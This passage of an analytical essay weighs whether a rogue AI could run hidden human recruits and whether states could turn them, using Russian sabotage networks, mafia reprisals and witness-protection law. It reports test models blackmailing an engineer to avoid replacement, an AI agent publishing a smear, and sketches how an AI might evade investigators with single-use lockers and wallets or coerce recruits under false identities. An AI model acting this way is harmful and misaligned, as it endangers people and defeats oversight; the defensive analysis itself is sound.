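Russia's recruiters post advertisements in bulk. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia’s sabotage network* (2026) reports that the news outlet Vot Tak found more than 20 million Telegram posts from roughly the first half of 2026 that promised easy money but hid the real work, such as arson. On 12 May alone, about 10,000 nearly identical advertisements named the same contact, "Jan Pol". The accounts often last only a few days. Recruiters also pay $100 to anyone who brings in another saboteur.

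Advertisements are much easier to find than people who will act on them, though. The SBU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* counts just over 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in Ukraine in 2026, up to some point in the summer. That is roughly 70,000 advertisements for each recorded act. The comparison is rough, since many of the posts appeared outside Ukraine and the periods may not match, but it suggests that willing arsonists are scarce. It is easier to find people who will carry a box for $25, so an AI could replace its couriers much faster than Russia replaces its arsonists.

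A rogue AI would also not be limited, as the Russian system still is, by how many messages a human recruiter can answer. The man behind "Jan Pol" told an undercover reporter that he spent 18 hours a day at his computer answering 100 to 150 messages, besides managing the people he had already hired. He may have been exaggerating, but a person has to do this work, and an AI could hold all those conversations at once.

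Arrests have not stopped the campaign. The SBU recorded 870 incidents of sabotage and terrorism in 2025, almost a third more than in 2024, although it had detained hundreds of people by then. Its 2026 figure may not be comparable, because the SBU doesn't say whether it counted in the same way, so the slower pace it suggests may not be a real decline. In the rest of Europe, ICCT added only 12 incidents from the second half of 2025 and early 2026 to its record, which now stands at 151, but it also added 29 older ones that had just come to light, including 20 from 2024. Many recent plots will presumably come to light late too, and ICCT judges that the campaign has not abated.

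Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the arrests. The ease of replacing recruits also settles only half of the dispute, because the AI can lose more than the recruit. If a courier tells the police about a warehouse, the AI may lose the warehouse, and hiring another courier won't recover it.

### Ukraine's reporting chatbot

In December 2024 the SBU launched a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB-man" for people whom Russian intelligence had tried to recruit. According to the SBU's *‘Burn the FSB-man’*, users report the app through which they were approached, the proposed target, and the recruiter's phone number or nickname. A report with much less information than this would not be useful.

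The service received about fifty reports in its first week, according to dev.ua's *Fifty appeals were received by the SBU in a few days*. It had received more than 5,000 by late April 2025 and more than 18,000 by 25 February 2026, or about 1,300 a month between those two dates. An adviser to the head of the SBU gave the 18,000 figure in LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026). The country was at war, and its government had put up posters, paid for television spots and sent officers into schools to explain the danger.

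It is harder to tell what the reports achieved. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025) credits the chatbot with helping to detain more than 600 people over 18 months. But the chatbot was less than five months old at the time, so it can't have contributed to detentions made during most of that period. The SBU official the article quotes gave the number of detentions without linking it to the chatbot.

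The SBU also says it stopped 262 acts of sabotage or terrorism at the planning stage in 2025, 164 of them involving home-made bombs. For the part of 2026 it has reported, it says it and the police solved 249 cases and prevented 84. These totals reflect everything the authorities did, including surveillance, intercepted messages and ordinary police work, and no official figure isolates the chatbot's effect.

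The clearest success the adviser described didn't involve the chatbot either. A few days after officers gave a talk at a school in the Ternopil region, a student told a juvenile police officer that somebody had tried to recruit her. Her report prevented a crime, and the authorities identified the handler. She had done no work for him and knew nothing about his organisation, but she still had his messages.

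She was not a defector, and neither are most people who use the chatbot. It asks about recruitment attempts, and the SBU urges people to report before any crime takes place, so most reports must come from people who refused an offer. They had nothing to confess and no income to give up. The 18,000 reports therefore reflect the public's willingness to cooperate far more than defection. But they do show that a government can get a lot of information about a hidden employer from people who had little contact with it, which is most of what the optimists need for this part of their case.

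Someone has to read all of these reports. *Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that a similar Russian service took almost 147,000 calls that year, of which the FSB considered almost 16,000 significant for an investigation. That is about 11%, though the FSB's standard may be lenient or strict. If Ukraine's chatbot had the same rate, about 2,000 of its 18,000 reports would be useful.

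### Putting small reports together

Suppose a rogue AI is equipping a hidden workshop. It hires 200 couriers for one trip each and has them leave parts in 20 storage lockers, ten couriers to a locker. It pays them from ten cryptocurrency wallets, 20 couriers to a wallet. Later, one courier in ten reports his delivery. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each courier decides independently whether to report.

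Each courier who comes forward knows only one locker and one wallet, but together they could tell investigators as much as an excellent inside source. A locker stays secret only if all ten of its couriers keep quiet. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so investigators can expect to learn of about 13 of the 20 lockers. The chance that all 20 couriers who share a wallet keep quiet is only 12%, so investigators would probably find about nine of the ten wallets. Investigators could then see in the ledger the payments to about 175 couriers, most of whom had not come forward.

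Investigators would still have to link those payments to names, which they can do only if the couriers changed their money at an exchange that checks identities. Many of the cash desks RUSI describes require hardly any documents.

The AI could defend itself by never using a locker or wallet twice. With 200 of each, the same 20 reports would give away 20 lockers and 20 payments, with nothing obvious to connect them. This would work, but the AI would have to rent ten times as many lockers, fill the wallets from sources that don't lead back to one another, and have all 200 lockers emptied by someone who would then know every address.

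Jobs can also be linked in ways nobody planned. Six months after Gherus's fire, another Moldovan accepted an offer over WhatsApp to burn military vehicles in Ukraine. He too filmed his work with a sign reading "Ukraine Against", and the same Telegram channel published the videos. An investigator could see that the two jobs were connected even if neither man knew the other existed. Russia wanted the publicity, so it left what amounted to a signature, but an AI buying laboratory equipment would have no reason to leave one.

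This depends on somebody comparing the reports. RUSI's *Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'* points out that European authorities treat a warehouse fire as arson and the watching of a military base as espionage or suspicious behaviour. Each label is sensible, but classifying incidents separately can hide that they belong to one campaign. The couriers in the example might report to a dozen police forces in several countries, and most of them would be describing something that isn't a crime. An officer in Lyon who hears about an odd parcel has no reason to call the police in Leeds. Twenty reports are little more useful than one unless a single office collects them and can search them by address, account and wallet.

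### Recruits who would know more

In a Russian network, middlemen would be especially useful informants for police. UNITED24 Media describes two people behind one recruit. A man known as "Green" arranged graffiti, spying and arson and helped others turn cash into cryptocurrency, and a user nicknamed "MOT", who ranked above him, oversaw the payments. Either could have described far more jobs than the recruit could. An AI doesn't need middlemen, because it can give all the instructions and keep all the accounts itself. This is a serious loss for defenders, who would find fewer middlemen to persuade to defect.

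People who lend an AI their names would be much harder for it to do without, and they would see more than any courier. The tenant of a warehouse can let the police in, hand over the electricity bills and describe months of deliveries. The director of a front company can provide its bank statements and a list of suppliers. Someone who rents servers in his own name can say which data centre they are in and perhaps help investigators copy what is on them before the AI can delete it. But there may be other copies he doesn't know about.

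Laboratory staff and site foremen also belong on this list, even if they are mistaken about the purpose of their work. They have spent weeks with the equipment, and a specialist who heard them describe it might work out what it was for.

There would be far fewer of these people than couriers, and some would know they had done something seriously wrong. But couriers' reports could help a government find them. If ten couriers each reported leaving a box at the same warehouse, the police could look up who had signed the lease and make him their offer.

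## Whether an AI could watch its recruits and punish defectors

The man who signed the warehouse lease might refuse the police's offer even if he wants to accept it, because his employer knows his name, his bank account and perhaps where his children go to school. To frighten him into silence, the employer must be able to notice him wavering, find him if he leaves, and hurt him or his family. The Sicilian Mafia could do all three in its own towns. A rogue AI would do some of these things better than the Mafia and the rest much worse.

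### Noticing that someone is wavering

Many people who work online already accept close surveillance. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) reports a survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers in 15 European Union countries. About 78% said that software tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications, and 53% that it recorded their screens or keystrokes. A rogue AI that asked a freelance programmer to install a time tracker would be making a normal request.

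The request would seem stranger in other kinds of work. A courier who earns $25 for carrying a box, for example, would probably wonder why he had to let his employer read his messages. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six rich countries. In Japan, only 32% of managers said that their firms used software to monitor staff. Among firms with no algorithmic management software, staff resistance was the second most common reason for not using it in five of the six countries, after cost.

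These tools also measure work rather than loyalty, and the surveys don't show whether software can detect that a worker is about to betray an employer. Workers dispute even its assessments of whether they did the job properly. *Resilience through resistance* (Williams and Rani, 2026) reports that 86% of workers on platforms for very small online tasks had had work rejected, and that many thought the rejections were unjustified. Workers have an interest in saying so, but customers do sometimes give bad ratings to avoid paying.

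Workers have also found ways round the software. Williams and Rani describe people who share accounts, buy good ratings, ignore the app's prompts and agree terms with clients privately. If two people share an account, an AI may be studying one while the other delivers the parcels. Workers also trade advice in social-media groups, so taskers may be less isolated than pessimists assume. A tasker could easily ask the group whether anyone else has had a strange job from the same client.

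Unions give ordinary employees some protection from automated management and surveillance, but a rogue AI that employed people in secret would never have to negotiate a union contract. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) found that about 38% of American union members had a contract with at least one clause on these practices.

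A teenager from Kharkiv, whom journalists call Oleg, deceived his Russian handlers without any help. InternetUA's *80 тисяч гривень за бомбу* (2026) retells an interview in which he says they paid him for about a month to build a bomb, mostly in his bedroom. He deliberately worked slowly because the money kept coming, and he collected 70,000 to 80,000 hryvnias, a little under $2,000. The handlers eventually pressed him into leaving the bomb by a police station, where it exploded without hurting anyone. An AI might have demanded proof of progress more often, but Oleg would still have chosen what to show it.

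An AI would have an advantage in reading the messages themselves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an office assistant and came to believe that its company was misreporting a safety result. It could not contact outsiders itself, so it turned to an employee named Jenny. In its private reasoning, it described her as "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her evidence, thanked her for believing it and told her she didn't have to do anything. She eventually posted a question it had drafted.

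Another AI played Jenny, so the simulation can't show how well a model reads a real person. But Claude did judge Jenny's nerve from her messages and choose its words accordingly. A rogue AI could do this with thousands of recruits at once, and sympathy alone might keep many of them from defecting.

The AI would still struggle to interpret a recruit's silence. When a mafioso stops turning up, his associates know something is wrong. But a tasker usually disappears after he has finished a job and been paid, so the AI can't easily tell whether he has gone to the police or found other work.

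False alarms would be another problem. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI has 1,000 recruits, 20 of whom are thinking of going to the police, and its monitoring flags 80% of those 20 but also 10% of everyone else. It would then suspect 16 people who are wavering and 98 who are not. The mistakes would do the AI little harm if it only stopped hiring all 114, but if it threatened them, it would show 98 people who had no plans to talk that their employer was dangerous.

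### Finding someone who has left

A mafia may have known a member's family for decades, while an AI would have to look them up, though it could do so very quickly. YeckehZaare found that many marketplace listings ask workers to prove their identity, so an AI might have a recruit's identity documents before he did any work. Texty.org.ua's *Game over. Analysis of Russian methods of recruiting Ukrainian teenagers* describes how Russian recruiters search registries and leaked databases for a target's relatives, debts and legal problems. Some also demand that he install a program that monitors his phone. An AI could run the same searches on every recruit on the day it hired him, without having to decide which recruits were worth the effort.

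An AI would have more trouble than a mafia finding a defector who left his phone behind and went to stay with a friend in another town. A mafia might hear of him from a cousin, a barman or a corrupt policeman, but an AI would have to hire strangers to look for him, and any of them could tell the police about the search. The AI would also need to know that he had defected, and a courier who quietly gives the police a statement after his last delivery looks the same to it as one who has just stopped taking jobs.

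A defector's relatives may be easier to find than he is, because they have jobs and schools to go to. In 2021 Italy was protecting more than 1,200 collaborators of justice and about 5,000 of their relatives, or about four relatives per collaborator, according to Giornale di Sicilia's *Trent'anni fa la legge sui pentiti. Oggi oltre seimila sotto protezione* (2021).

### Reprisals against Italian families

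Santino Di Matteo began cooperating with the Italian authorities in October 1993 and named the men who had carried out the bombing that killed Falcone. A month later, four mafiosi dressed as policemen kidnapped his twelve-year-old son, Giuseppe, from a riding stable. They and their associates held the boy for 779 days, then strangled him and dissolved his body in acid, according to *Missing*, an account by Italy's anti-mafia police, the DIA. The Local's *Italian family of child dissolved in acid by mafia* (2018) reports that the kidnappers wanted Di Matteo to withdraw his testimony, and that he refused.

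The Mafia had already murdered the mother, sister and aunt of another collaborator, Francesco Marino Mannoia, in 1989. He carried on testifying too.

The Italian state also kept finding new witnesses despite the murders. *Los colaboradores de la justicia entre el pentitismo y la calumnia*, a Spanish-language article on Italian collaborators, gives an earlier count of 1,037 former criminals under protection, 375 of them from the mafia. By 2021 there were at least as many collaborators. These totals include people who had defected years before, so they can't show whether the murders slowed new defections. Some mafiosi surely kept quiet because of what had happened to Giuseppe, but nobody can count them.

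The Mafia's reprisals even created new informants, because it needed people to kidnap, guard and kill its victims, and several of them later talked. A witness statement, *Omicidio di Costantino Lucia, Costantino Leonarda e Marino Mannoia Vincenza*, records that one of the men who killed Mannoia's relatives discussed the murders with a cousin in prison, and the cousin told the authorities. Giovanni Brusca, who had ordered Giuseppe's death, began cooperating after his own arrest in 1996. Gaspare Spatuzza, who also took part in the crime, became a state witness and received 12 years, while five others got life, according to ANSA's *Five life sentences confirmed for boy's Mafia killers*.

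This difficulty would be worse for a rogue AI, because it can't physically attack anyone and would have to hire someone who could. Some people do take such work, and dev.ua describes Telegram channels whose organisers offer recruits $1,000 to take part in beatings. But someone who answered an advertisement would lack the loyalty of the Mafia's killers, who had grown up with its code of silence. He would know that he had committed a serious crime, and he could give prosecutors the victim's name and the messages that ordered the attack, which is more than most couriers could trade for a lighter sentence.

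### Threats and killings in Ukraine

Russian handlers rarely meet the teenagers they recruit in Ukraine, so they intimidate them from a distance, as an AI would have to. Texty.org.ua describes the usual sequence. The recruiter first asks for something small, such as a photograph of a military vehicle, and assures the teenager that nothing can happen to a minor. Once the teenager has done something illegal, the recruiter quotes the criminal code and points out that criminal responsibility begins at 14. He may also threaten to tell the parents or to publish intimate photographs.

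The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia recruits Ukrainian teens for sabotage, Ukraine races to reach them* likewise reports that handlers have used hesitant teenagers' past acts to blackmail them. An AI could do all of this by sending messages.

Other threats depend on physical power. Korabelov.info's *Prisoners are being used for blackmail* (2026) reports an SBU warning that Russians were phoning the families of prisoners of war to demand military information, sometimes with the prisoner on the call. Russia can do this because it holds the prisoners, but an AI would need a government or an armed group to hold hostages for it.

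Handlers have also killed recruits who did as they were told. In March 2025 two boys, aged 15 and 17, carried a bomb to the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk for Russian handlers. According to an SBU adviser quoted by LB.ua, the handler tracked them by phone and set off the bomb when they arrived. One boy died and the other lost both legs. The Irish Times' *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers* (2025) reports the remote detonation as an allegation and adds that the blast injured two bystanders.

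The handler treated these boys as disposable. He wasn't punishing them for defecting, because they weren't defecting. Viktor Yahun, a former deputy head of the SBU, told Texty.org.ua that the Russian services can use a child only once or twice. A handler who thinks this way has little reason to spend money hunting down a recruit who leaves, unless the recruit knows something important. An AI would probably make the same calculation about a courier.

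Cruelty of this kind also gives the authorities an argument for persuading recruits to defect. The SBU now warns families, with the help of well-known television presenters, that Russian handlers kill minors by detonating packages the minors are carrying. The police add that it is never too late to come forward, even for recruits whose handlers are blackmailing them, and that a court will count doing so in their favour.

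Vasyl Bohdan, who heads the juvenile department of Ukraine's national police, told The Kyiv Independent in 2025 that successful recruitment of children had fallen "exponentially" over the previous year. But minors made up about a quarter of the suspects the SBU had arrested by June 2025, and still a quarter of Russia's recruits for 2025 as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. Even if Bohdan is right, the school visits and the reporting chatbot may have contributed more to the fall than fear of the handlers did.

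### Blackmail by AI models

AI models have also used blackmail themselves in tests. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) reported experiments on 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. In the best-known one, the model faced replacement and had information that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic built the scenarios so that a model could reach its goal only by doing harm, so the rates don't predict how often these models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

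Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail. They concluded that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any cases in which the model acted by itself. Claude seems to have treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In one experiment, training on documents about the company's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

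Later models did much better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, and it still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. It may also have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of that recognition. They also describe a run in which a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

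This progress makes a well-trained model less likely to turn to blackmail. It is less reassuring for people recruited by a rogue AI, because if an AI acts against its developers' wishes, its training has already failed in some important way. The experiments still show that models can find a person's secret in a set of emails and recognize how to use it.

### Why secrecy gets in the way

A threat deters only people who know about it. In Sicily everybody knew what the Mafia did to informers, so it seldom had to state the threat. A rogue AI that posed as a small delivery company would have no such reputation, and a courier who found his parcels odd could mention them to the police without fearing retaliation. If the AI revealed what it was to frighten him, it would also give him something far more important to report.

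Punishing defectors in secret would not help the AI much either. A mafia murder warns everyone who hears about it. If an AI ruined one courier, the others would become more afraid only if they learned why, and in that case the police would probably find out too.

An AI could partly avoid this by making its threats under a false identity. Russian handlers did so in a case that 24 Канал's *Российские спецслужбы, выдавая себя за СБУ, заставили подростков совершить диверсии* (2026) reported in October. They used fake accounts of girls on Telegram dating chats to get to know teenage boys near Kyiv. The girls then vanished, and a supposed Ukrainian officer told the boys that the girls were under arrest for treason and that they could face charges as accomplices. One 17-year-old, who never knew who was really threatening him, set fire to a logistics company's lorries to escape the invented charges.

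So an AI doesn't need a terrifying reputation of its own if it can pose as the police or a gang. But each disguise has a drawback. A courier threatened by a supposed gang learns that his parcels weren't innocent. A fake policeman can keep his victim away from the real police only until the victim calls a published police number or tells his parents.

Exposing someone's secrets also requires no accomplices. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (February 2026), Shambaugh describes rejecting code that an AI agent had submitted to matplotlib, a popular charting library he helps maintain. The agent then searched the internet for personal information about him and published an article, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

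The AI's operator later came forward anonymously but didn't explain why he had left it running for six days after the attack, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's follow-up post. Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual but thinks a similar one would work today against the right person. He also points out that having done nothing wrong doesn't protect a victim, since an AI could send the victim's family a fabricated picture.

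Exposure is probably the most serious threat an AI could make, but if the secret is a crime the recruit committed for the AI, revealing it brings the police to his door and gives him every reason to tell them what he knows. Russian handlers sometimes betray teenagers to the SBU after a job because the teenagers know so little, and an AI could do the same to a courier. It would have to be much more careful with the man on the warehouse lease, whose arrest would lead the police to the warehouse. Threatening to reveal an affair or private photographs would work better against him, as long as he had such a secret and cared more about it than about prison. But the AI would lose its hold over him once it published the secret.

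A recruit may also keep quiet because he believes the AI sees everything, whether or not it does. He wouldn't have to be very sure. In the earlier example, the guilty tasker would be slightly better off coming forward if he were 95% sure the state would keep its promise, but a 2% chance of a reprisal as bad as the punishment itself would keep him silent. The Mafia had to kill people to make its threats credible, whereas news reports about what AIs can do might frighten an AI's recruits without the AI having to hurt anyone.

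But frightened people don't always stay. Constant supervision helped drive people out of the Viet Cong, and it hurt morale among the guerrillas in Malaya. A recruit who thinks his employer reads all his messages may decide he will never be safe while he works for it. Whether he then goes to the police depends on whether he thinks they can protect him.

### Whom retaliation would hold

Retaliation would hold coerced helpers more firmly than other recruits, since fear is what keeps them working. But they are also likely to leave as soon as somebody removes the threat, as the forced recruits in Vietnam did when they saw a chance. For example, an official whom the AI is blackmailing over an affair might free himself by telling his wife.

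The threat of punishment would also keep some paid helpers from defecting, mainly those with a crime or a private secret to hide and a family at an address the AI knows. An AI would probably threaten to expose them before it tried violence, because it could do that alone. A front man with a clean record and no embarrassing secrets would have less to fear, at least until the AI could find someone willing to hurt him.

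Fear of punishment would mostly not stop unwitting taskers from talking. They don't know there is anyone to fear, the AI may never learn that they have talked, and few of them know enough to be worth punishing. The exceptions are those the AI can trick into committing a crime and then threaten under a false name. Teenagers seem especially vulnerable to this.

Committed believers don't need threats. But one who began to doubt could be in more danger than any other recruit if he lived among fellow believers, as cult members often do. They would notice his doubts without any software and would know where his family lived. Some might punish him without being paid, and they would be less likely than hired strangers to tell the police about it.

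## Whether defenders could make a believable offer of amnesty and protection

A recruit willing to risk his employer's revenge still has to trust the government. If he is sure he has broken no law, he only needs somewhere safe to report. An amnesty is for people who have broken the law or fear they might have, and many people doing tasks for an AI would struggle to tell whether they had.

### Who needs an amnesty

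*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines, mostly under English law, who would be responsible for a crime that an AI agent organised through hired people. In one example, the AI agent splits a terrorist attack into errands that are each legal. One person buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, and others rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will take place and buy tickets for it. Someone who knew about only one errand would be an "innocent agent", a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without his knowledge. Krook cites an old case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, but not the wife.

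A court can normally convict someone of helping with a crime only if it finds that he knew the crime's essential facts. But a tasker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may still be guilty through wilful ignorance. A courier making his fourth midnight delivery to the same locker, at three times the usual pay, might have trouble convincing a jury that he suspected nothing. Because he can't predict what a jury would decide, he may want an amnesty even if he is innocent.

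He also has reason to fear that the police would concentrate on him. Krook points out that if nobody can trace the person who set up an AI agent, the taskers may be the only people involved that the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold them responsible. This would usually be the case with a rogue AI, since no person gave the orders.

Reporting early would not necessarily clear him either. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person in England who helps with a crime, believing that someone will commit it, can be guilty even if nobody does. So a courier who guessed what the fertiliser was for could be guilty even if he went to the police before the attack. Krook, however, says that people who help with a crime that never goes ahead are generally safe from prosecution unless they encouraged it.

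### What strict liability would do

Krook worries more about too little punishment than too much. The paper examines five situations, each with four parties: the user, the agent, its developer and the tasker. A party is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations and escapes liability altogether in nine. To close this gap, Krook would hold users and taskers responsible through intent, recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) or, for risks that are common knowledge, strict liability (punishing people for what they did regardless of what they knew). Krook doesn't work out the details for taskers or discuss leniency for those who report themselves.

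There is a decent case for fining couriers who carry unexplained parcels for unidentified employers. The threat of a fine would make couriers ask more questions, and some would turn the job down. The AI would then have to pay more or spend time inventing better explanations. Krook also suggests that courts may come to expect taskers to take reasonable care with AI employers, for example by checking where a huge transfer of money came from before accepting it.

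Strict liability could deter honest taskers from coming forward. An honest tasker can now report an odd parcel without fear, but under strict liability he would be admitting an offence. Like the guilty tasker in the earlier example, he might need to be more than 90% sure that the state would keep its promise before he reported anything. In the earlier example of 200 couriers and 20 storage lockers, one courier in ten reported his delivery, and investigators could expect to find 13 of the lockers. If strict liability reduced the reporting rate to one in fifty, and the AI replaced any couriers who were frightened off, investigators could expect to find only about four.

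A legislature could avoid most of this damage by exempting anyone who reports promptly, provided taskers trusted the exemption. They would still have a reason to be careful, but the penalty would fall on those who kept quiet after they began to suspect something.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Suppose the man who leases the warehouse offers to tell the police what is inside it in return for immunity (a promise not to prosecute him) and a new home in another city. Before he talks, the government badly wants the address and will agree to almost anything. Once it has the address, it has nothing more to gain from the deal, but it still has to pay his rent and face newspaper stories about a criminal who went free. A prosecutor might then decide to charge him after all. He can foresee this, so he may stay silent even though the deal would have left both him and the government better off.

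Making a believable offer of amnesty and protection is a commitment problem. A promise is credible if the recipient has reason to think the person who made it will keep it even after doing so becomes burdensome.

Governments can have a selfish reason to keep their word, because future informers are watching. Suppose protecting the tenant costs $1 million, and the government expects another 100 informers, each with information worth $200,000. If a broken promise would scare off a fifth of them, betraying the tenant would cost the government $4 million in lost information, so it should pay for his new home. But if it expected only four more informers, the betrayal would cost it just $160,000, and it would do better, in this narrow sense, to cheat him.

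The figures are invented, but the calculation suggests that an AI's recruits may have more reason than mafiosi to fear that the government will break its promise. Italy has needed mafia informers for decades and will probably go on needing them. A government fighting one rogue AI needs informers only until it has shut down the last copy, and most prosecutions would come after that. It would still want ordinary criminals to trust its offers, but a politician facing an angry public might not give that much weight.

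Something other than self-interest, such as a statute, therefore has to hold the government to its promise. In England, the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 lets a prosecutor give an offender a written immunity notice. Nobody can then prosecute him for the offences it lists, except in circumstances the notice sets out. Having the promise in writing also protects the offender if the prosecutor is replaced, because the new prosecutor can't claim that the offender misunderstood a conversation.

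Courts can enforce promises too. The United States Supreme Court held in *Santobello v. New York* (1971) that if a prosecutor's promise helped persuade someone to plead guilty, the prosecution must keep it. In 2021 Pennsylvania's highest court threw out Bill Cosby's conviction for sexual assault. A district attorney had announced that he would not charge Cosby, who then testified in a civil case. A later district attorney used that testimony to prosecute him. Cosby had spent almost three years in prison before the court ruled, so a recruit who knew of the case might expect courts to enforce promises slowly.

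American law can also reduce what prosecutors gain by betraying a witness. When federal prosecutors compel a witness to testify under use immunity, they can't use his testimony, or any evidence it led them to, against him. They may still be able to convict him, but they have to prove that they got all their evidence from somewhere else.

### What Ukraine offers its recruits

Ukraine has had to think about people who take online jobs for an enemy, so its rules are a useful comparison. When the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched its reporting chatbot, it guaranteed confidentiality and warned that anyone over 14 could face up to ten years in prison for sabotage. Its announcement, *SSU calls on Ukrainians to report attempts of recruitment for arson*, contains no promise of leniency for people who have already done a job. This is probably fine for its main audience, who have refused an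 offer, but a teenager who had already burned a lorry would mainly learn how long a sentence he could face.

Ukraine's criminal code is slightly more lenient. A citizen who accepts a hostile task from a foreign state escapes liability for treason if he does nothing to carry it out and reports it voluntarily. Foreigners who spy on Ukraine can escape liability even after they have started, provided they stop, report themselves and thereby help to prevent the harm. Anyone who voluntarily hands in a bomb or a gun escapes punishment for possessing it. Russia has a rule similar to Ukraine's for foreign spies, but also applies it to its own citizens.

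These clauses are better than a vague assurance because a recruit can read the condition and see whether he meets it. But the Ukrainian treason clause doesn't help someone who has already acted, who can only hope that a court will give him credit for confessing. It also covers only tasks from foreign states, foreign organisations and their representatives, and a rogue AI is none of these. A state that wanted to cover an AI's recruits would have to add them to the law. The rule about preventing harm would probably be the better model, because most recruits would learn what they were doing only after they had done some of it.

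### How such promises have held up

The record of the American witness protection programme could reassure a nervous recruit. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Witness Security* says that the agency has protected more than 19,250 witnesses and relatives since 1971, usually giving them new identities and money for basic living expenses, and that nobody who followed its rules has been harmed or killed. The agency is describing its own success, and its claim excludes anyone who was killed after breaking a rule, such as by visiting home. Even so, the record is impressive, given that these witnesses were hiding from people with strong reasons to want them dead.

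Getting into witness protection is harder, because the police agency, the federal prosecutor and the Marshals all vet each witness before an office of the Justice Department makes the final decision. Nobody has a right to protection. The witness protection statute, published on govinfo, shields the United States and its officials from civil liability for any decision to give or refuse protection.

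Prison Legal News' *Failure to protect federal informant's wife not actionable* reports that the FBI told an informant's wife she should consider moving or entering the witness protection programme, warned the local police, and did nothing more. She sued and lost because the court held that officials were entitled to decide whether protecting her was worth the cost. Witnesses who enter the programme sign a memorandum of understanding, which binds them more firmly than it binds the government. Under the section reproduced in Justia's *§ 3522. Probationers and parolees*, witnesses on state probation or parole can lose it if they break the memorandum's terms.

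Northern Ireland's supergrass trials went wrong for a different reason. In the early 1980s, the police persuaded members of republican and loyalist armed groups to testify against large numbers of their former comrades in return for immunity or lighter sentences. Judges sitting without juries at first convicted many people on this evidence, but the appeal court later began to overturn the convictions. In 1986 it quashed those of 18 people against whom Christopher Black, an IRA member with immunity, had testified. Another large trial had collapsed in 1984 because the judge didn't believe the main witness, Raymond Gilmour. Gilmour later complained publicly that the security services had abandoned him.

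The state has since put such deals on a firmer legal footing. Gary Haggarty, who led a unit of the loyalist Ulster Volunteer Force, made a formal agreement under the 2005 act and admitted more than 200 offences, including five murders. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to about six and a half years instead of 35, and he was released within months because of time already spent in custody. The state kept its word even though many people would have liked to see him in prison for life. But when he testified in 2023 against a man accused of two of the murders, the court acquitted the defendant.

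Defenders against a rogue AI could avoid much of this difficulty. A supergrass is valuable mainly if a judge believes him, and he has an obvious motive to invent accusations. Investigators looking for a rogue AI would want to know where its machines are, and they can check a recruit's answer by going there. If the state pays for facts it can verify and doesn't require recruits to accuse anyone, lies will be less profitable and easier to catch.

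Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas shows what can happen when a state forgives people but can't protect them. About 14,000 fighters laid down their weapons after the 2016 agreement, according to Lederer's *Colombia's new government* (2026). El País's *Firmantes del Acuerdo de Paz han sufrido homicidios y otras violencias* (2026) reports that prosecutors at the tribunal set up under the agreement count 533 former fighters killed between 1 December 2016 and 30 October 2026. El Espectador's *La JEP le pone la lupa a los crímenes contra firmantes* (2026) gives a figure of 521.

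That is almost 4% of them in just under ten years, an annual rate roughly 15 times Colombia's general murder rate of about 25 per 100,000 people. The comparison exaggerates the danger of having signed, because former guerrillas are mostly men and many live in the country's most violent districts. *JEP alerta por violencia contra firmantes de paz* (Morón, 2026) reports that 17% of signatories have been killed or suffered other grave harm, such as kidnapping or being forced from their homes. Two-thirds of the killings took place in municipalities for which the authorities had already issued warnings. Eighteen people died in 2026, which the attorney general's office describes as an improvement on the year before.

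These fighters' deaths show that a government can know where people are in danger and still fail to keep them alive. The deaths don't measure the risk of defecting, because the fighters disarmed together under a treaty and most of them had not informed on anybody. The tribunal now argues that bodyguards and armoured cars are not enough without decent housing and steady work.

A later government can also turn against the promise. The tribunal offers lighter punishment to former fighters who testify truthfully about their crimes. President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026, has threatened to dismantle it, according to *12 signatories of Colombia's peace process killed so far in 2026* (Dorado Suaza, 2026). The agency that helps former fighters reintegrate reportedly faces a 37% budget cut in 2027. The tribunal's president warned that cuts to the tribunal's funds would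 endanger the legal certainty of the people appearing before it. One of them, Gerardo Moreno Santana, was murdered in September while taking part in a case about the FARC's gravest crimes.

Even a recruit who trusted the government making the offer would have to consider whether later governments would honor it. Prosecutors can charge someone with a serious crime well over ten years after it was committed, and the government may have changed by then.

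### What is harder when the employer is an AI

#### Forged offers

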